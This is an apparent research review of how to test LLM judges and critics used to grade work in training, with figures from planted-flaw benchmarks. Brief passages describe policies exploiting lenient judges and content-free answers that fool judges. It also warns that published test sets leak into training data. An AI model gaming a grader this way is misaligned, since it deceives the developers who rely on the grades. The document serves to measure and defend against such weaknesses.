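Suppose a comment takes five minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another ten. If missing the bug would waste an hour later, the comment is worth making when it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If missing it would waste only 15 minutes, the chance must exceed 60%. A reviewer should therefore stay silent about many small problems even when it is probably right.

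Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance for a checker that supplies grades in training. It should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes it somewhat oversensitive. This fits the experiment in which wrongful passes did somewhat more harm than wrongful rejections at the same J. But a policy trained on an oversensitive checker's grades may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, so Trębacz and colleagues advise against using one model for both jobs.

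The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors revised the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. These figures are weak evidence of how many bugs the reviewer missed, and an author may follow a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. DoorDash, a delivery company that built its own reviewer, warns that acceptance rates and thumbs-up ratings can make a reviewer look useful when its comments are merely plausible.

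A better test uses bugs that people have already confirmed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 code changes from public projects, each with a bug that someone later fixed. Half of the bugs were noticed during the original review and half only afterwards. The table compares results for two Claude models released about five months apart, averaged over both halves.

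| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the bug in its first comment | 36.2% | 42.3% |
| Found the bug in its first five comments | 47.7% | 71.9% |
| Average number of comments | 2.3 | 6.3 |

The newer model finds many more bugs, but much of the gain comes with nearly three times as many comments. The benchmark counts only known bugs, so the extra comments could be other real problems or false alarms. *CR-Bench* (2026) is designed to show the difference by dividing the number of useful comments by the number of worthless ones.

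Yang and colleagues also estimate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They calculated this figure and did not test people working with the agent. By definition, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs, and the agent caught 64.2% of the half they missed.

Results were up to 25.5% worse on 800 further changes from one company's private code. In the public projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the private code. A reviewer usually has to know how the rest of the program works to find the other bugs.

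### Training the critic and the author together

A critic trained on a policy's early mistakes may be less useful once the policy has improved. Several groups therefore train the two together, which also offers a new way to discourage invented flaws. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), training alternates between critic and policy, and a critique earns a reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the policy acts on it, and the revision improves that aspect of the answer. A critique that invents a flaw should earn little, because fixing the flaw doesn't improve the answer. But these writing tasks have no answer key, so a judge must still decide whether the answer improved, and a lenient judge could reward a useless revision.

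*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses questions with known answers. A weak model criticises a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model then revises it. The critique enters the training data only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful. Without the second check, a vague critique could get credit for a correction that the stronger model made on its own.

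Other methods pit a role that creates errors against one that finds or corrects them. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) uses GRPO to train two roles in turn, one that writes wrong answers with hard-to-notice errors and one that diagnoses them. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) has a single model corrupt part of a correct solution and then learn to reach the right answer despite the corruption. Both methods use models to create errors, whereas CriticGPT relied on contractors to insert bugs, and both can produce new errors as the critic improves.

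When the work is code, running it can show whether a flaw is real. The survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes ACE, in which an adversary writes inputs meant to make programs fail. The system runs the candidate programs on these inputs and favours inputs that make some programs fail while others still work. It does not favour an input that makes every program fail, which may happen because the input is invalid.

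The author also has to learn when to ignore a critic. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) trains an author with one helpful critic and one misleading critic. The misleading critic learns from critiques that led the author to change a right answer to a wrong one, while the author learns to declare such critiques baseless. *ReCrit* (2026) trains the author with a reward that depends on whether its answer was right before and after the criticism, which distinguishes correcting a mistake from abandoning a correct answer.

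### Turning a critique into a grade

Reinforcement learning needs a number, so a developer has to convert the critique into a score. One way is to take off points for each confirmed flaw:

grade = full marks − sum of the deductions for confirmed flaws

Suppose a critic reports a security hole worth 6 points, a missing comment worth 1 and a crash worth 4. If a second verifier confirms the first two but finds that the crash can't happen, the grade is 3 out of 10. Without that check, the deductions would total 11 and the program would get 0.

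The result depends on how many claims the critic makes. If the critic reports three imaginary flaws in every sound answer and the verifier has a 10% chance of wrongly confirming each one, about 27% of sound answers will lose points. With ten such claims per answer, about 65% will.

The other way is to have the critic write its critique before choosing a score, as DeepSeek's verifier does. The critic can then weigh how serious the flaws are and how they relate to one another. But the format doesn't force the score to follow from the critique, so the meta-verifier also has to check that the problems justify the score.

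Shao and colleagues combined the two approaches to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier critiques and scores the proof several times.
2. For every critique that reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks the problem several times, and a majority must confirm it.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If none of the critiques contains a genuine problem, the proof gets a 1. In unclear cases, the researchers discard it or send it to an expert.

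A single grading attempt can reject a proof, but only if its reason for doing so survives a check. The resulting labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that they agreed well with experts' judgments. A flawed proof still gets full marks if every attempt misses the flaw.

### Whether critiques make the grade less lenient

Writing a critique can reveal a flaw that a yes-or-no verdict misses. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether code contained an inserted bug. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critic models still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

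But requiring a critique doesn't by itself stop a model from passing flawed work. In Kong and colleagues' main test, eleven models had to analyse 888 proofs and explain their verdicts. The table's last column counts a flawed proof as caught only if the model's reasons also matched the expert's.

| Model | Sound-pass rate | Catch rate | J | Catch rate with sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 0.52 | 55.1% |
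| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 0.49 | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 0.43 | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 0.34 | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the better proof writers in the study, yet it passed more than 60% of the flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 was much less lenient, but it gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. The study never ran the test without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations made any of these models stricter.

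A critic model can also find a serious flaw but treat it as minor. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system of cooperating models for open mathematical problems, accepted a proof that human referees later rejected because it relied on an unsupported claim. When the researchers showed the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, it partly identified the critical passage as the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. Having seen earlier versions of the work may also make a critic more lenient. On another problem, *ProofCouncil*'s regular critic, which had seen previous rounds, accepted intermediate versions of an incomplete solution seven times, while a fresh critic rejected all of them.

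Kong and colleagues' experts separate fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which need only a small correction. A developer could use this distinction to tie the grade to the critique, so that one confirmed fatal error always fails the proof. The critic would then be less able to list a flaw and still pass the work, but it would still have to decide which errors are fatal. GPT-5.5 was often too strict about this. It rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or an unusual choice of notation, as a serious error.

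*The Critic Can Hurt* (2026), a study of critics that guide automated searches, found that the searches tolerated random errors from a critic but not errors that consistently pushed in one direction. It recommends comparing every critic with a control that has no critic. A developer can apply this to grading by comparing the judge's J on the same labelled work with and without a critique.

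## Testing graders with deliberately flawed work

A developer can compute a judge's J only with work whose quality is already known. Experts can label that work, but flawed examples may be scarce. In Jain and colleagues' programming feedback, where 92.5% of the items were sound, experts would have to label more than 1,300 items to find 100 flawed ones. A quicker method is to insert a known error into sound work and check whether the judge detects it. OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs this way to train CriticGPT, and such edits can also test any judge.

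### How the test works

1. Collect pieces of work that a trusted reference has found sound, ideally written by the policy in training.
2. Copy each piece and change one thing, so that the copy deserves to fail. Record the change and its location.
3. Check that the change really is an error and that the rest of the copy is intact.
4. Shuffle the altered and unaltered copies together. Show them to the judge one at a time, in separate conversations, with the prompt it uses in training and no hint that anyone has altered them.
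5. Calculate the catch rate from the altered copies and the sound-pass rate from the unaltered ones.

A tester can start with a proof that every continuous function on the closed interval from 0 to 1 has a maximum, then change "closed" to "open". The claim is now false, because f(x) = x gets ever closer to 1 on the open interval without reaching it. The rest of the proof can stay almost the same, so a judge that recognises the theorem without checking its conditions will pass both versions.

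A judge that passes 96% of the unaltered copies and 70% of the altered ones has a J of 0.26, the difference between the two pass rates. Testers need both pass rates because a judge that rejects everything also catches every altered copy.

The originals may also contain unplanted errors. A judge that rejects an original because of such an error looks too severe, and if it rejects the altered copy for the same reason, it gets credit for catching a planted flaw it missed. Testers can avoid giving this credit by having the judge name the flaw and counting only the planted one. A person or another model then has to match the judge's reasons to the list of planted flaws.

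### Choosing and checking the flaws

An average catch rate can hide a kind of error that the judge nearly always misses, so testers usually plant several kinds at several levels of severity. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used three levels for errors in research papers. A subtle numerical error was a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, a clear one was two swapped digits, and a blatant one was percentages that added up to more than 100. The levels are comparable only within one kind of error, since a subtle misquotation may be harder to notice than a subtle slip in arithmetic.

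Dividing the flaws into many kinds leaves few of each. If a tester spreads 200 flaws evenly over ten kinds and the judge catches 10 of the 20 in one kind, its true catch rate for that kind could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

Models can write flaws in large numbers, but many are unusable. *FormalRx* (2026) started with about 17,000 mathematical statements, each with a correct translation into a computer-checkable formal language. Claude Sonnet 4 introduced errors from a fixed list into the translations, producing 70,000 candidates. About 56,000 compiled, and a second model confirmed the error in 52,521 of those, so a quarter of the candidates were rejected. People should still inspect a sample, because the second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

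If a model rewrites a paragraph to insert an error, the judge may react to the change in style rather than to the error. Testers can control for this by making harmless edits of the same size to some of the sound copies, which the judge should still pass.

### An early test of five judges

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) included such harmless edits in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer 500 prompts and then damage its answers in 22 ways, such as replacing a fact with its opposite, miscalculating a sum or ignoring the requested format. People reviewed the alterations, and the final set had 1,884 flawed answers and 516 with harmless changes, mostly paraphrases.

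The researchers tested five judges and counted a flaw as missed if the score didn't change. When the judge had a reference answer, they counted a flaw as missed if the flawed answer got full marks. On average, the judges missed more than half of the flaws. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results with three prompts.

| Prompt | Writing flaws missed | Factual flaws missed | Instruction flaws missed | Reasoning flaws missed | Harmless edits not penalised |
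|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Rubric added | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
| Reference answer added | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that the simple prompt worked better than the rubric, but it may mostly have produced less stable scores. The last column shows that GPT-4 Turbo also changed its score for 29% of the harmless edits with the simple prompt, compared with 4% with the rubric. Subtracting the share of flaws missed from the share of harmless edits left alone gives a rough J. For factual flaws, J is 0.17 with the simple prompt and 0.23 with the rubric. J is also higher with the rubric for instructions and reasoning, but slightly lower for writing.

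Llama 3 70B is a more extreme case. With a reference answer, it missed at most 5% of the flaws in any category, but it gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless edits, so its rough J was between 0.08 and 0.12. Without the harmless edits, it would have looked like the best judge in the study.

All five judges are now old. The study's lasting contribution is its design, which recent tests have applied to much longer work.

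### Flawed research papers

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. For each paper, they made a clean copy and three altered copies, usually with four errors each. Twelve AI reviewers wrote reports, and a panel of three models decided whether each report mentioned the planted errors. The panel was unanimous 93.5% of the time.

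With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. A 978-line prompt with detailed instructions raised Claude's figure to 53.3% and Gemini's to 37.3%, but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. The table breaks down the astrophysics results for four reviewers given detailed instructions. Claude Code is an agent that ran Opus 4.7 with tools for fetching papers and doing calculations. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which must retrieve the cited papers and check calculations by running code.

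| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |

The results support the idea that judges pass flawed work because they can't check it. Claude caught more mathematical and numerical errors when it could run calculations, and Skepthical, which had to read the cited papers, caught the most citation errors. Skepthical lost this advantage on the machine-learning papers, where three reviewers that didn't have to read the cited papers caught between 57.8% and 60% of the citation errors. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models already had more knowledge of that literature. GPT-5.5 also caught the most errors overall on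 those papers, 81.1% against Skepthical's 76.7%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

On the clean copies, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and claims about mathematics were the main source of false alarms. Skepthical may have had an advantage here, because its own mathematics module decided whether the mathematical claims were right.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Because an omission leaves no incorrect text to find, the reviewer has to know what the paper should have contained.

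Litvak didn't run the reviewers on clean copies or check whether their other comments were correct. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors with 512 comments, while Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 with 227. Without false-alarm figures, nobody can tell whether GPT-5.5 is the better reviewer or caught more errors only because it commented more. Litvak also only spot-checked the planted errors, so a few may not be errors.

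Other tests give much lower figures. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system caught 27%, and three systems built on a large Qwen model caught between 15% and 21%. In some failures, the reviewer had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the final review. These figures aren't directly comparable with Litvak's because the reviewers and the flaws both differed. A judge's catch rate can change a great deal from one set of flaws to another.

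### Answers with no content

The simplest test is an answer that contains nothing relevant to the question. Any judge should reject such an answer, and nobody has to check whether it is flawed. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that some judges often passed these answers, even when the prompt included the correct answer. Larger models weren't reliably better at rejecting them. Having the judge reason first and vote five times lowered the error rate of one Qwen model but raised that of a smaller one.

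The researchers then trained judges to reject such answers. They took 160,000 graded answers from an earlier project and added 20,000 answers that they had cut off before any real content and labelled as wrong. They excluded the empty answers used in the test from this training data. The table compares three versions of the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version of the judge | Empty answers passed, average | Empty answers passed, worst case |
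|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained with the 20,000 extra examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary training as a judge accounted for most of the fall in the average, while the extra examples mainly helped with the worst cases. Adding these examples didn't make the judge noticeably worse at normal grading. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on one benchmark and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder version.

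Zhao and colleagues didn't use the new judge to train a policy. Gupta and Joshi describe another study that trained a policy with a judge that had been taught to resist known weaknesses. Over ten runs, wrongful passes fell from an average of 655 to 42, and the judge's training prevented the kind of collapse seen with the original judge. But a new search found other inputs that the improved judges passed 9% to 31% of the time, so rejecting every empty answer is only a minimum standard for a judge.

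### Correcting a score with the measured error rates

The error rates from a planted-flaw test can also correct a judge's pass rate, using the formula behind Jain and colleagues' regression:

true share = (pass rate + catch rate − 1) / (sound-pass rate + catch rate − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is with an imperfect test.

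Suppose a judge catches 60 of 200 planted flaws (30%), passes 96% of sound work and passes 85% of a policy's answers. The estimated share of sound answers is then (0.85 + 0.30 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.30 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.26, or about 58%, which is 27 points lower than the raw pass rate.

With only 200 flaws, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 37%, which alone widens this estimate to between 45% and 67%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that also includes the uncertainty in the sound-pass rate. If the 96% came from 200 sound pieces and the policy's pass rate is known exactly, the formula gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 71%.

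A developer could instead have people grade 200 of the policy's answers directly, which would give a margin of error of about 7 points either way. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes on pairs of chatbot answers, Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to grade answers directly with using them to correct a judge. Direct grading would give a more precise estimate for all seven judges they tested. Correcting the judge makes more sense when the judge is accurate or when planted flaws make the labels easy to get.

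*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a more accurate judge, GPT-5.4, to decide whether reviewers of the same paper had made similar points. On 164 test pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a J of 0.84. At that J, a one-point error in the judge's overall rate changes the corrected figure by about 1.2 points, compared with almost four points when J is 0.26.

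The correction is unbiased even if the test set and the policy's answers contain different shares of sound work, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both. If the judge in the example catches 30% of planted flaws but only 20% of the policy's natural ones, the true share of sound answers is 31%, not 58%.

### Planted and natural flaws

The method's main uncertainty is therefore whether planted flaws are as easy to catch as natural ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared faulty programs written by students with faulty programs written by models imitating them. Annotators mistook 84% of the models' programs for human work and rated the models' errors as more plausible than the real ones. But more than two-thirds of the models' errors were faulty conditions or mistakes at the boundaries of a range. The students' errors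 were more varied, and 28% fitted none of the study's named categories. A judge that does well on the models' errors could therefore still miss the kinds of errors students make.

Errors inserted into prose can be easier to recognise as artificial. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people examined 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into research papers. They found that 34% didn't fit with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. The researchers argue that awkward wording should make the errors easier to find, so a reviewer's poor score is still evidence of a real weakness. By the same reasoning, a good score is weak evidence that the reviewer would catch natural errors.

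Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Human reviewers, for example, had more trouble finding the bugs inserted to train CriticGPT than finding natural bugs. Whether planted flaws are harder or easier to find probably depends on how testers write them and how they find the natural ones.

A set of planted errors can also have a different mix of error types from real work, which skews the overall catch rate. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code caught 91% of the numerical errors and 27% of the citation errors. Its overall catch rate would be 59% with equal numbers of each, but 40% with four citation errors for every numerical one. Litvak notes that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers.

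Even artificial errors that closely resemble natural ones may not be adequate substitutes for every purpose. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model on artificial multiplication errors that covered nearly all of the mistakes it made by itself, yet it still did not learn to correct its own work. Although the experiment concerned training rather than testing, it is a reason to measure a judge on natural errors instead of assuming that similar-looking errors will give similar results.

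The best check is to collect some flaws that occur naturally in the policy's outputs, have experts confirm them, and compare how often the judge catches these and planted flaws. With 100 natural flaws and 200 planted ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so this check would reveal only a large gap.

The two rates must also count the same thing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge of AI agents carrying out transactions found only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The researchers warn against using this figure in the correction formula to estimate how many individual conversation turns were flawed, because a judge may catch patterns and single turns at different rates. They also point out that when such a judge reports almost no failures, this is weak evidence that there are few.

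### Repeating the test during training

A judge's error rates can differ sharply between the models it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two small models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On biology, the judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. On mathematics, the values were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. When Fiedler used error rates measured on one model to correct the scores of both, one of the biology comparisons confidently ranked the wrong model higher. In his simulations, a large enough difference in J made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one.

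A policy changes during training, so a judge's error rates on its early outputs may not hold for its later ones. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. A long run also needs checks in between, since the judge may begin to fail well before the end. At each check, the developer should plant flaws in the policy's recent answers instead of reusing the original set.

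A test that uses fresh planted flaws can still miss some lenient grading. Training rewards whichever mistakes the judge passes, so the policy's natural flaws may become harder for that judge to catch while the planted ones stay as easy as before. The judge's catch rate on planted flaws would then hold steady while its grading of the policy's answers got worse. To detect this, the developer can have a reference judge or an expert look for flaws in answers that the training judge passed, and add any confirmed ones to the next test.

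The test set must also stay out of the training data. A judge trained on it may memorise the particular flaws, and a policy trained on it may imitate them or learn which ones the judge misses. A developer who trains the judge on planted flaws should also reserve some kinds of flaw entirely for testing, because a judge trained on a hundred swapped digits may catch the next one without getting better at catching other kinds of flaw.

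Published tests are especially likely to end up in training data. Zubeldia and colleagues chose papers published after the models' training cutoff, but they then released the errors, so later models may have seen them. Litvak also published his set and accepts that this "kills its utility". He argues that the method is more valuable than the particular errors, since others can repeat it with ten new papers.
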